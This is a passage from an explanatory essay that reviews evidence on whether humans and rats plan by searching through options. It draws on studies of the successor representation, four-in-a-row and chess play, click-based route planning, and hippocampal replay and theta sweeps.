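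Leaving out instructions matters too. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022) tested 21 people who weren't told which feature of the first shapes determined what came next. As a group, they showed a model-free influence but no detectable model-based one. People can't plan with a model they don't have, so a study that leaves them to discover the rules partly measures how well they do that. This supports Shah's doubt that people can search when they don't know the rules.

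### Storing where an action leads

So far a learner either calculates from one step to the next or stores a finished value. There is a method in between, called the successor representation, which stores how often the learner can expect to visit each place in future. To value a starting point, the learner multiplies the expected visits to each place by the reward there and adds up the results. In symbols,

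*V* = *Mr*

where *r* lists the rewards, *M* is the table of expected visits and *V* lists the resulting values.

Suppose a bus takes Ruth from the old town to the station and on to the harbour, where there is a café she values at 10. Nothing at the other two stops matters to her. From many rides, she has learned this table, which counts the stop where she is now as one visit:

| Starting from | Visits to old town | Visits to station | Visits to harbour |
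|---|---|---|---|
| Old town | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Station | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harbour | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Boarding in the old town is therefore worth 1 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10. If a friend tells Ruth that the café has closed, she changes the 10 to a 0, and the value of boarding in the old town drops to 0. She doesn't have to ride the bus again or think through the stops.

Suppose instead that the café stays open, but the bus route is cut short at the station. Ruth discovers this one day while waiting there. She corrects the station row to 0, 1, 0, so boarding at the station is worth nothing. But she has not travelled from the old town since the change, and her old town row still contains a visit to the harbour. The next morning she values the bus from the old town at 10 and gets on. If she had worked through the route one stop at a time, she would have remembered that it now ends at the station. A model-free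 Ruth, who had stored only "boarding here is worth 10", would have made the mistake in both cases.

The table is a summary of single steps. *T* lists the chance of going from each place to each other place in one step, and *Reward Bases* (2024) gives the general formula as

*M* = *I* + *γT* + *γ*²*T*² + …

where *I* counts the present visit and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later ones. For Ruth, *γ* is 1 and the sum ends after two steps, because the bus does. Once she has added the steps together, she can no longer tell from the old town row that the way to the harbour goes through the station.

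Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people make Ruth's mistake. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes a task of this kind. People first see two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then see the sequences again from the second image onwards, with one change. Either the rewards have swapped places, or the third images have swapped places along with their rewards. Finally, people choose between the two first images. Either change reverses which first image is the better choice. A planner would recognise this, but a model-free learner would not, because it has not returned to the first images since the change.

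In two experiments, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted well when the rewards changed, but less well when the sequence changed. Model-free learning can't explain the first result, and a perfect planner would have adjusted equally well to both changes. But a person who relied entirely on the successor representation should not have adjusted to the changed sequences at all. A mixture of the successor representation and step-by-step planning fits the results better than either does alone.

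An imperfect planner might also explain them. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) includes simulations of a planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards but only 0.3 for transitions. This planner would be slow to adjust when the sequence changed, even though it always calculates step by step. Which explanation fits best also depends on the task. In a maze task reported in *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning* (2026), blends of model-based and model-free learning explained people's choices better than the successor representation did.

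### Taking the best or taking the average

Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, developed a trial-by-trial test for the successor representation. In an online treasure hunt, 100 participants repeatedly sailed to one of two islands and then chose one of the two merchant boats there. Between voyages, a randomly chosen boat visited them at home, with or without treasure. If treasure on a visiting boat made a participant more likely to sail to that boat's island, the participant must have had some model connecting the boat to the island, because the visit involved no choice of island for simple reinforcement to strengthen.

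Choices between the islands also distinguish planning from the successor representation. A planner values an island by its better boat, since they would choose that one on arrival. The successor representation averages the boats' values, weighted by how often the person has been choosing each. Suppose the two boats' odds have just swapped, so that the boat the person used to pick nine times in ten now has treasure 20% of the time and the other has it 80% of the time. A planner values the island at 0.8, while the successor representation values it at 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Someone who relied on the successor representation might therefore avoid a good island because of their old habits there.

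Kahn and Daw found signs of both methods. Treasure on a visiting boat had more effect when the other boat at its island had recently disappointed, as expected if people take the best. It also had more effect when the person had chosen that boat on their last visit to the island, as expected if people average. People also shifted between the methods. The successor representation had about 60% of the weight after changes that left the same boat better at each island, but about 34% after changes that reversed which boat was better. The estimates moved in this direction for 93 of the 100 participants, although the analysis assumed that individuals resemble the group, which tends to make them look more alike than they are.

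Kahn and Daw could explain the same choices with a single calculation that has an adjustable setting, so the two methods need not come from separate systems in the brain. At one extreme, the calculation averages over past behaviour. At the other, it takes the best option at each step, which requires more precise computation. On this view, people put more effort into planning when their usual expectations become unreliable.

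### Using a model without comparing plans

The treasure hunt rules out the possibility that people only repeat what was rewarded before. They connect things they learned separately, which a stored value for each island couldn't do. It is harder to tell when they make the connection. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people simulate outcomes when they choose, when they receive a reward, and when they rest between trials. Someone who wins on blue after choosing A might think "B next time" while the coin is still on the screen, then press B a few seconds later without further thought. Their choice is model-based, but they looked ahead before the choice came up.

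Choices in these tasks are also weak evidence of how many candidates a person compares. Even a purely model-free learner compares the values of A and B and tends to take the higher one, as Barnett's key-collecting agent did with its possible moves. A model-based learner differs in where those values come from. Someone who works out what A and B are each likely to bring, and chooses on that basis, meets the search requirement in a very small way, with two candidates and one bit of selection. Kuperwajs and colleagues define planning similarly, as mentally simulating possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value.

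But people could produce the same choices by reasoning backwards. After the rare win, a person might want to return to the blue pair, remember that B usually leads there, and press B. They would have used a model and pursued a goal while considering only one action. Under Sourbut's account, this could still be search, but under Vendrov's it would not be.

The two-step task is too small to distinguish a person who evaluates every sequence from one who thinks only of the way back to blue. With two symbols, two pairs and two options in each pair, there are only eight sequences, and both people will usually press the same key. Their choices would differ more often in a problem with many steps, where the first idea is often a bad one and nobody has time to examine every alternative.

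## How do people search when they deliberate, and how many options do they compare?

Four-in-a-row is a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. It has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, whereas the two-step task has only eight sequences of choices. Anyone who looks ahead in four-in-a-row must therefore ignore almost all of these positions. To find out how people do this, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, wrote an algorithm that searches for good moves and tested how well it predicted human play.

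The algorithm first needs a quick way to judge a position. It counts useful patterns, such as two pieces side by side with room for four, or three in a line with the last square empty. Each kind of pattern has a weight, and the value of a position is roughly

value = sum of weight × (own patterns − opponent's patterns)

with an adjustment for pieces near the centre and some random noise. Suppose an open pair is worth 1 and an open three is worth 4. A player with three open pairs who faces one open three then has a position worth 3 − 4 = −1.

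The algorithm improves on this initial estimate by looking ahead. Suppose Black has two promising moves, initially valued at 2.3 and 1.8. The algorithm starts with the better one and considers three replies, which would leave Black with 4.8, 5.2 or 0.3. White would choose the reply that leaves 0.3, so Black's move is worth only 0.3, and the algorithm turns to the other move. This is called best-first search because it always extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. At each point it also prunes any move that looks much worse than the best one available. After each round it may stop at random and play the move with the highest current value.

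To reproduce human mistakes, the researchers added lapses of attention. For each move, the algorithm ignores a random selection of the patterns on the board throughout its search. It can therefore miss a chance to win immediately, as people sometimes do.

Ten numbers determine how the algorithm plays, including the weights, the pruning threshold and the rate of lapses. Van Opheusden and colleagues set these numbers separately for each of 40 people, so that the algorithm's simulated moves matched that person's as closely as possible. Each time, they held back a fifth of the moves for testing, and the algorithm predicted 40.8% of those correctly. On a board with 18 empty squares, a random guess would be right less than 6% of the time.

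The researchers also followed 30 people over five sessions of play. To best match their play, the algorithm had to look about one move further ahead in the last session than in the first, even though the players were playing faster. Their ratings rose by about 90 points, of which the researchers attributed 46 to fewer lapses of attention and 36 to deeper planning. They found the same two changes in 1,000 people who played the game on their phones.

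A person who chose moves the way this algorithm does would show three of the four marks of search. They would not show retargetability, because the algorithm's patterns and weights suit only one game.

### Playing as if one searched

A model can predict what people do without working the way they do. A physicist could predict where a fielder will run by calculating where the ball will land, although the fielder probably makes no such calculation. Similarly, the four-in-a-row algorithm might predict people's moves without choosing them the way people do.

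The four-in-a-row search algorithm's accuracy in predicting people's moves isn't enough to show that people search a tree of possible moves. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stockfish, a chess program that plays above grandmaster level, picks the same move as human players 35–40% of the time. That is nearly as often as the four-in-a-row algorithm predicts people's moves correctly, though no human examines nearly as many positions as Stockfish. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes a neural network that predicts people's moves in four-in-a-row, which researchers used to find where the search algorithm goes wrong. A neural network can learn to predict a move well directly from the board, without searching a tree.

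Van Opheusden and colleagues also asked 30 people who knew the game to watch short stretches of play and say whether the players were humans or copies of the algorithm. The observers were right 55.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. This shows that the algorithm's play looks human, but a system that works quite differently could pass the same test.

In a more informative test, the researchers removed the algorithm's search, so that it played whichever move looked best at first glance. This version predicted people's moves less well. The two versions differed most in positions with several reasonable moves whose merits become clear only much later. In one such position, the move that looks best at first glance loses, and a player has to work through a forced sequence of ten moves to find the one that draws.

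The researchers then tested the algorithm on behaviour they had not fitted it to. Its predictions of how long people would take over each move had an average correlation of 0.35 with the actual times, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. This is modest support, since a hard position might slow people down whatever method they use. In another experiment, the researchers tracked the eyes of ten players, who tended to look at the squares the algorithm visited in its search, including some it reached only seven moves ahead. Someone who relied on first impressions would have less reason to look at those squares, although nearby pieces might have drawn the players' eyes there anyway.

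These results are strong evidence that the players looked ahead at least some of the time, but weaker evidence about how they did it. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared their algorithm with 22 alternatives and presented it as a simple representative of a class of models, not as the only one that fits.

The estimated depth is also uncertain. The algorithm matched people best when it looked four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, but the players reported looking less far. One reason for the gap is that the algorithm stops at random, so it often keeps searching after the choice is effectively settled. A more sensible stopping rule gave lower estimates, though they still rose with practice. When the researchers varied the time limit from 5 to 20 seconds per move, people with more time appeared to plan more deeply but didn't play any better. In the fitted model, this is because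 they overlooked more patterns when they had more time, and it isn't obvious why they would.

### Clicking through a plan

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by making people's searches visible. In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues showed people a web of 12 circles, each hiding a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. People had to choose one of six routes, each passing through three circles. Before setting off, they could click on any circle to see its value, losing one point per click. Recording the clicks can reveal much more about the search than recording only the final choice, because there are six routes but 479 million orders in which a person could uncover all 12 circles.

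The researchers analysed data from 51 people, who each solved 30 of these problems. In 98.6% of cases, people took the best route given what they had uncovered, which is direct evidence that their choices depended on their evaluations. About 82% of the time, they clicked on a circle along the unfinished route with the highest expected total, much as the four-in-a-row algorithm extends the most promising line. They also became more willing to settle for a route as they uncovered more of the web.

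They searched sensibly but imperfectly, earning about 6.5 points per problem, compared with 9.3 for a strategy that makes the best possible trade-off between clicking less and finding a better route. They stopped searching too early much more often than too late. They also preferred to uncover the first circle on a route before the second, even though the two were equally informative, perhaps because they were used to imagining events in the order they happen. But in later experiments with similar webs, people usually started at the far end when the largest gains and losses were there.

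Participants' clicks are better evidence of how people search than of whether they normally search, because the researchers drew the decision tree for them and nobody could do better than chance without uncovering something. Looking up a fact is also different from working out the consequences of facts one already knows.

A puzzle in which players can see the whole board avoids the last problem. Amir, Tyomkin and Hart (2022), in *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, gave 915 people unfinished games similar to four-in-a-row, some on boards of 100 squares. The players had to find a move that would force a win within three to five moves. They could try out moves for both sides on a practice board before they answered, but they could also have worked out the answer in their heads or guessed.

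On average, participants tried between 21 and 40 moves, depending on the puzzle. A standard search algorithm needed to examine 49 positions for the easiest puzzle and 97,098 for the hardest. Participants hardly searched more on the harder puzzles, yet their success rate fell only by a factor of two or three. They may have stopped early partly because they were doing paid online work and wanted to finish. But they still solved some puzzles after looking at a tiny fraction of the positions the algorithm needed, so they must have been good at choosing where to look.

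### Keeping the tree small

People can save effort by abandoning a line of thought when it leads to something bad. Amir and colleagues cite experiments by Huys and colleagues in which people stopped considering what lay beyond a large loss, even when this cost them money. Suppose one route loses 70 points and then gains 140, while another loses 20 and then gains 20. The first is better by 70 points, but a person who stops at the large loss never considers the 140-point gain.

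Someone who hated large losses but didn't prune would avoid that route too. Putting the gain before the loss would help to tell the two kinds of people apart, because a person who prunes would already have counted the 140 points when they reached the loss, while a person who hates large losses would still be reluctant.

The players in Amir and colleagues' puzzles narrowed their search in a different way. After trying a move, they concentrated on the lines on the board that ran through it. The researchers gave some people the same puzzle with the best first move for each side already on the board. These people tried a much wider variety of next moves than people who had reached the position by making those moves themselves. Part of the difference may come from skill, because only people who found the best moves reached that position unaided. People who narrowed their search more were also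 more likely to miss their opponent's winning moves. In simulations, however, narrowing the search this way was usually the best strategy for a player with limited capacity to search.

People can also look a few steps ahead and then rely on experience for the rest. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model called plan-until-habit, which values a plan as

value = rewards over the first few steps + stored value of where those steps lead

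The choice is a habit if the planner looks no steps ahead and relies only on the stored value, and it is fully planned if they look all the way to the end. Ruth might calculate how long the bank and the post office will take, then favour a route that leaves her at the harbour because her afternoons there usually go quickly. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, this model can explain why people plan less deeply under time pressure and why they shift gradually from planning to habit as they practise. The four-in-a-row algorithm similarly uses its quick pattern count to judge the positions where its search stops.

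A planner can save more effort by simplifying the problem before searching. Ruth's table of queues, for example, leaves out most of the town. *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (Kryven, Wyeth and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that people mainly represent the parts of a map that matter for their route. Kryven and colleagues asked 30 people to look for hidden exits in mazes that contained repeated sections. People tended to search one section at a time, even where a more efficient path would have cut across sections. The model that best predicted these paths works out how to search a section once and reuses the answer whenever that section reappears.

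A person who does this goes from searching to following a stored plan within a single maze.

### Chess players and their clocks

Psychologists have studied planning in chess for much longer, but they agree less about it. In 1946, Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. He proposed that strong players build a decision tree, following one line for a while, then returning to the start and searching a little deeper each time. But the players' reports showed no difference in search between stronger and weaker players. The stronger players did remember positions better, because they recognised familiar groups of pieces, which psychologists call "chunks".

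Psychologists still disagree about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) discusses this question in a comment on the four-in-a-row study. Kuperwajs and colleagues review evidence on both sides. Some studies, like de Groot's, found no difference in search between experts and novices, while others found that experts search more deeply. Researchers have also made players choose moves under time pressure or while counting backwards, which should interfere with search more than with recognition. This hurt experts' play more than novices', so the experts had apparently been relying on search. One compromise is that players progress from novice to expert through better search, and from expert to grandmaster through better pattern recognition.

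Recognising patterns and looking ahead may not be separate abilities. In four-in-a-row, practised players remembered the patterns that matter in the game better than novices did. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that seeing these patterns clearly lets experts evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead.

This dispute matters less to whether humans are optimisers than it may seem, because it is about what makes one player better than another. If a grandmaster and a club player examine similar trees of moves, both are still searching, and the grandmaster's advantage must come from something else.

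Russek and colleagues looked for signs of search in how long people think. They analysed 12.5 million online games and used Stockfish to estimate how much a player would gain by looking further ahead in each position:

benefit = chance of winning after the deep-search move − chance of winning after the shallow-search move

The shallow search looked one move ahead and the deep search looked 15. In one position, the best move according to the shallow search is to take a pawn with the queen. The deep search shows that this allows a rook sacrifice that leads to checkmate, and its best move is to offer a queen trade instead. Thinking is valuable in this position, but it has no benefit in positions where both searches produce the same move.

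Players spent longer on positions where thinking had a greater benefit. In ten-minute games, they took about 6.7 seconds longer on average when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about two-thirds of a second. Stronger players adjusted their time more closely to the benefit.

This fits well with the idea that people use the extra time to look ahead, but the time alone doesn't show whether a player is comparing several lines or checking a single move for danger. The results also don't imply that players consciously calculate whether thinking is worthwhile. Russek and colleagues point out that simpler rules could produce the same pattern. For instance, a player might have learned to slow down whenever the king looks exposed. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, nobody yet has a theory that describes step by step how people plan in chess.

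### Playing a game for the first time

Experts have had years to build up patterns and stored values. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied people who had neither for the game they were given. They assembled 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants. The games differed in board size, how many pieces a player could place in a turn, and what counted as winning. In some, the first player to complete a line lost.

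In one experiment, 302 people played a selection of these games against each other, once each. A model that looked only one move ahead predicted their moves better than two other models in 37 of 41 games. It scored each legal move by how far it would advance the player's own goal and how much it would block the opponent's, then usually favoured the moves that scored well. The other two were a version of the four-in-a-row algorithm that looked about five moves ahead and a model that moved at random. The one-move model predicted moves less well in tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and in some of the games where completing a line loses. Towards the end of a game, when there were fewer moves to consider, deeper models predicted moves about as well as the one-move model.

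This is hard to reconcile with the four-in-a-row study, in which people already seemed to look about five moves ahead in their first session. But they had played for half an hour by the end of that session, whereas Collins and colleagues' participants played each game only once. The random stopping rule also made the four-in-a-row estimates too high. In the newer study, the deeper model also judged positions differently, so depth alone may not explain its poorer predictions.

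Even a one-move search can count as search, though a very shallow one, because it evaluates moves by what they would lead to. The experiment also provides good evidence of retargeting, the mark that the four-in-a-row algorithm lacks. People read a description of a new goal and immediately chose moves that served it, without any training on that game. The retargeting was limited, however, because all the games were played by placing pieces on a grid.

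Collins and colleagues also asked 238 people who had only read the rules how likely each side was to win. Their answers varied about as much as if each person had imagined five to seven complete games and counted the results. The range of five to seven is again fitted to the answers, and nobody observed the imagined games.

### Three or four options

The models fitted to people's moves can't be used to test Barnett's guess that the brain considers at most three or four alternatives. They evaluate every legal move at least briefly, including all 36 on an empty four-in-a-row board. They might still predict people's moves quite well even if people dismiss most squares without evaluating them.

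The practice board in Amir and colleagues' experiment offers a better test. The 21 to 40 moves people tried there were part of a tree of moves and replies, not alternatives for a single choice. Someone who considers three first moves, three replies to each, and three answers to each reply will try 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 moves. Barnett's figure of three or four options could therefore be right for each step, even though the whole search covers dozens of positions and 27 lines of play. The counts are rough, since people may have tried the same move twice or considered moves without clicking on them.

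Barnett also seems to be right that heuristics exclude most of the possibilities. A large board with 80 empty squares allows nearly half a million sequences for the next three moves. People who try 39 moves have ruled out almost all of these before they start comparing, but the comparison can still determine whether they find the winning move.

In experiments that Adam Morris and colleagues published in 2021, people tended to think of options that had served them well in the past, even when that past value was irrelevant to the current choice. They then compared those few options by the standard that mattered now. Somebody cooking for a guest who can't eat dairy might think first of lasagne, because people usually like it, and only then remember that it contains cheese. This supports the claim in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that people do most of their optimising implicitly,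 at least for the first stage, when options come to mind. In the second stage, people evaluate the options afresh, which they could not do from stored past value alone.

Sometimes only one option comes to mind. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders about decisions they had made at fires and found that they seldom compared alternatives. They usually recognised the kind of situation they were in, thought of a response, and imagined carrying it out. They went ahead unless they foresaw a serious problem, in which case they changed the plan or thought of another. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

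The commanders described these decisions from memory, and their reports may be incomplete. They may have dismissed other options too quickly to notice. But if the reports are roughly right, experts can make difficult decisions without the kind of comparison that Vendrov's definition of search requires. They still evaluate a plan before acting on it, which is enough to count as search on Sourbut's account.

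Suppose a fire commander thinks of sending a crew up the stairs, realises that the stairs may collapse, and decides to use a ladder. The commander has considered two candidates and rejected one. At the next fire, the stairs look sound, so the commander sends the crew up them without considering another option. If search requires at least two candidates, the commander was searching at the first fire but not at the second, even though the method was the same and only the state of the stairs differed.

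## Does brain activity show possible futures being tried out?

Fire commanders describe imagining a crew on the stairs before deciding, but their memory is our only evidence that they did so. Recordings of brain activity avoid this problem because they can show what the brain represents just before a choice. The most detailed recordings come from rats, in which implanted electrodes can pick up hundreds of neurons at once. Some of those neurons represent particular places.

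### Reading a place from a rat's brain

A place cell is a neuron that fires mainly when the animal is in one particular spot. Place cells are in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that both rats and people need for memory. Researchers can map where each place cell fires by recording many of them while a rat explores a maze. They can then use this map to infer a place from the firing, which they call decoding.

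Suppose one cell fires 20 times a second on average when the rat is in the left arm of a maze and twice a second when it is in the right arm, while a second cell does the reverse. In the next tenth of a second, the first cell fires twice and the second stays silent. Each spike from the first cell is ten times as likely in the left arm as in the right, so two spikes favour the left arm by 10 × 10 = 100 to 1. (The two cells together fire equally often in both arms, so the moments when neither fires favour neither arm.)

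With recordings from a hundred cells or more, a computer can repeat this calculation for every part of the maze, many times a second. In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) decoded the position of rats running around an eight-armed maze, typically to within 5 cm.

Sometimes the decoded place isn't where the rat is. If cells for successive parts of the left arm fire in order while the rat is in the stem of the maze, the decoder produces a path into the left arm. These paths take two main forms. When a rat moves, activity in its hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. Within each cycle, the decoded place tends to run ahead of the rat, which neuroscientists call a sweep. When a rat stands still or sleeps, the decoded place can run through a longer path in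 about a tenth of a second, during a brief burst of activity called a ripple. This is called replay because the path often repeats one that the rat has taken.

A path that runs ahead of the rat could be a plan, a memory, or a by-product of how the cells are wired together. To tell these apart, researchers have looked at when the paths occur and whether they fit what the rat does next.

### Paths the rat has not yet taken

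Rats at a junction sometimes pause and look back and forth. Psychologists in the 1930s named this behaviour "vicarious trial and error" to suggest that the rat was thinking about the future (Redish, 2016, *Vicarious trial and error*). Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, found that as rats made a decision, the location decoded from their brain activity swept ahead of them, first down one path and then down the other. Johnson (2008), in *On the use of cognitive maps*, adds that these sweeps went together with the looking back and forth, and that they depended on the task and the rat's experience. We would expect both results if the rat were deliberating.

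The best evidence of planning in replay comes from Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*. They put four rats, one at a time, into an arena two metres square with 36 small wells in the floor. On each trial, the rat first had to find liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well. It could then get more from a "home" well, which was a different well each day. For the first 19 trials of each day, the rat never had to return home from the same well twice, so it couldn't simply repeat a practised route.

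The researchers recorded 2,028 events, lasting about a tenth of a second on average, in which the decoded position moved between 40 cm and 2 metres across the arena while the rat stood still. When a rat was away from home, the home well was their most common endpoint. The events also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even in those first 19 trials. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the events matched that path instead and featured the home well less. Rats didn't tend to face the way they were about to go, so the events weren't just showing whatever lay in front of them.

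This looks like a route planner working with a new destination. It is good evidence of retargeting in rats, though of a modest kind, because the arena and the reward stayed the same and only the location changed.

Pfeiffer and Foster's finding is weaker evidence that the rat compared routes. The arena had no barriers, so the quickest way home was always close to a straight line, which takes no search to find. Pfeiffer and Foster did not know whether the events would also trace routes around obstacles. The rat may also have already chosen its destination, in which case the event would be more like rehearsing a route than choosing one. Pfeiffer and Foster speculated that an event might strengthen the connections for a particular path so that the rat could follow it afterwards.

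### Eight glances a second

To compare possible futures, the brain has to represent at least two. *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2020) reports that rats' brain activity represented both futures as they ran through a forked maze. Cells for the left arm fired in one theta cycle and cells for the right arm in the next, switching about every 125 milliseconds. The researchers counted 141 periods in which this alternation lasted at least four cycles, and 93 of these were individually unlikely to be chance.

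This could happen while the rats were running at about 50 cm a second, without their stopping or looking around. At that speed, a rat would have time for 16 cycles over the last metre before the fork, eight for each arm. If this is deliberation, it is very fast and goes on while the animal is doing something else.

The decoded activity did not reliably predict which arm the rat would choose. This is compatible with deliberation, because a rat that gave both arms equal attention would show no preference for the one it was going to pick. But the result shows no clear connection between the alternation and the choice. Judged by the four marks of search, the activity suggests several candidates but gives no sign that the rat evaluated them.

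The rat may not have needed to evaluate anything, because the task required it to alternate between the arms and the correct choice depended only on where it had been last time. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2021) reports that researchers could decode the coming choice from slower patterns of activity, well above chance, while the rat was still on the stem that both routes share. A rat might therefore have remembered which way to go while its sweeps continued to represent both arms.

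One reply, made in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* (2022), is that the sweeps represent possibilities in general, whether or not the animal is choosing between them. That may be right, but a brain that generates possibilities without using them is not searching.

### Sweeps into thin air

A more serious objection is that the alternation may have nothing to do with the arms. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded from the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input, and from a neighbouring region. Many neurons there are grid cells, each of which fires at many spots that form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. Because the pattern is so regular, researchers can extend it to places the rat has never visited and decode those positions too.

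The researchers first let 16 rats forage for scattered crumbs in an open box, with no fork and no particular goal. The position decoded from brain activity still swept outwards from the rat in each theta cycle, about 22 cm on average and about 24 degrees to one side of where its head was pointing. The next sweep usually went to the other side. Among sets of three consecutive sweeps, 80% alternated sides each time, compared with 61% when the researchers shuffled the directions.

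When rats ran along raised tracks, the sweeps pointed off the edges into empty space, where the rats could not go. In the box, the sweeps passed through the walls. They kept alternating in darkness, in a new room and during REM sleep.

On a raised track, the sweeps extend past the edge every quarter of a second, which would make little sense if the rats were weighing up routes. Vollan and colleagues think the sweeps are a way of looking around. They simulated an agent that aimed each sweep to overlap as little as possible with the earlier ones. The agent settled into alternating about 33 degrees to either side, much as the rats did. The researchers compare this with bats that point successive sonar beams left and right.

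The alternation could come from firing-rate adaptation, without any calculation of overlap. Neurons that have just fired are often harder to activate again for a moment. After a sweep to the left, the cells that point left are less responsive, so the next sweep goes right. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* (2025) presents a model circuit based on this principle. Such a circuit would produce options in turn without evaluating which was better.

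A sweep into empty space could look like a trip down the arm of a maze because a decoder that has learned only the maze has to assign every burst of activity to some part of it. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) simulated the consequences in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*. In their model, each sweep goes 40 cm in a straight line, 20 degrees to one side, so it ends about 38 cm ahead of the rat and 14 cm to the side.

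Suppose the rat is 38 cm short of a T-junction and the sweep goes left. Halfway through, the sweep is 19 cm ahead of the rat and 7 cm to its left, just outside the stem, which is 10 cm wide. The decoder places this point in the stem, the nearest part of the maze. The sweep ends in the left arm. The decoded path therefore seems to go up the stem and round the corner, although the sweep cut straight across the space between the stem and the arm. The next sweep does the same on the right, so the rat appears to be considering each arm in turn.

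Nakano and colleagues then analysed recordings that Vollan's team had made from one rat in an M-shaped maze. The rat had to visit the two outer arms alternately, returning to the middle arm each time. As it approached the fork, activity in its hippocampus alternated between left and right, as in Kay's experiment, and the matching entorhinal cells fired roughly 35 milliseconds earlier. The same alternation appeared on the way back, when the rat always had to go to the middle arm, and even at outer corners, where there was only one way to go.

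This counts against reading the alternation as a choice between arms, though a result from only one rat can't settle the matter. Kay and colleagues had found that individual cells were more likely to fire on every other cycle when a rat was approaching a choice than when it was running back down the middle arm. That seems to favour deliberation, but on the way back there were no arms ahead to the left and right, so a fixed alternation might have been harder to detect there.

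A fixed alternation doesn't explain everything either. Vollan and colleagues expected that training might align sweeps with paths to a goal, but their experiments mostly involved foraging and running along tracks, so they are a poor test of what happens when a rat has a destination in mind. Nakano and colleagues cite later studies in which sweeps leaned towards food or a goal. In one, by Comrie and colleagues, the decoded places changed with the rules and rewards, and some were too far from the rat for a scan of the nearest 20 or 30 cm to reach. But *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* (2022) reports that the goal quickly appeared in ripples as animals learned where it was, but that their sweeps did not shift towards it.

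To separate the two explanations, Nakano and colleagues propose a maze shaped like an F, with both arms on the right. A rat considering its options should sweep down one arm and then the other, whereas sweeps that merely alternate would go right and then left, where there is no arm. The researchers would also compare how well rats learn the F and T mazes. If the sweeps followed a fixed pattern and rats did worse in the F, they might still have been using the sweeps to plan, since alternating sweeps happen to cover both arms of the T. If they did equally well in both, they probably hadn't needed the sweeps.

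### Replay that ignores the next choice

This objection doesn't apply to replay, since its paths can be metres long and don't alternate. But Gillespie and colleagues found that replay may not be about the next choice. In their maze, only one of the eight arms gave a large reward at a time. Once a rat had found that arm, it kept giving the reward for 4 to 15 visits, then stopped without warning, and the rat had to search for the new rewarded arm. Before choosing an arm, the rat had to hold its nose in a port near the centre for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it plenty of time to plan and the researchers plenty of replay to decode.

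They allowed that a rat might replay the arm it was about to visit, or replay an arm to rule it out, as someone might picture last year's holiday and decide to go elsewhere. If both are allowed, nearly any connection between replay and choice would count as planning. But replaying an arm made the four rats neither more nor less likely to visit it next.

The rats instead tended to replay arms that had reliably given rewards, even after the rewards stopped, and arms they had not visited recently. Gillespie and colleagues concluded that replay helps maintain memories for later use.

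That account can also explain some of what Pfeiffer and Foster saw. Their home well was the one place that had reliably provided a reward all day, so rats might have replayed it for that reason alone. It is harder to explain why the events matched the rat's next path when it was going somewhere else. The tasks also differed. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had to get to a recently learned place from a new starting point, whereas Gillespie's were well trained, knew the way to every arm, and only had to remember which one was currently rewarded. Perhaps rats replay an upcoming path when they have to work out how to get somewhere.

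A third possibility is that replay is planning for later choices. Mattar and Daw, in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, propose a theory of which memories a brain should call up to evaluate its choices. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, such theories can explain which places rats represent when they aren't there, if we assume the brain picks the places most useful for evaluating decisions. A memory can be useful for that without affecting the next choice. Ruth might think about the harbour while resting at home, revise her opinion of it, and act on her new opinion the following week.

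Gillespie and colleagues' finding is therefore strong evidence against the idea that replay is a last-minute comparison of arms, but much weaker evidence on whether rats evaluate routes further in advance. Earlier evaluation is harder to test, because a replayed arm might affect a choice many trials later.

### Fast and slow simulation in people

Researchers can rarely put electrodes in a healthy person's brain, but they can instead use magnetoencephalography, which measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. It can't pick out single place cells, but it can follow changes over thousandths of a second. If each picture in a task evokes a recognisable pattern of activity, researchers can check whether those patterns appear in sequence while the person thinks.

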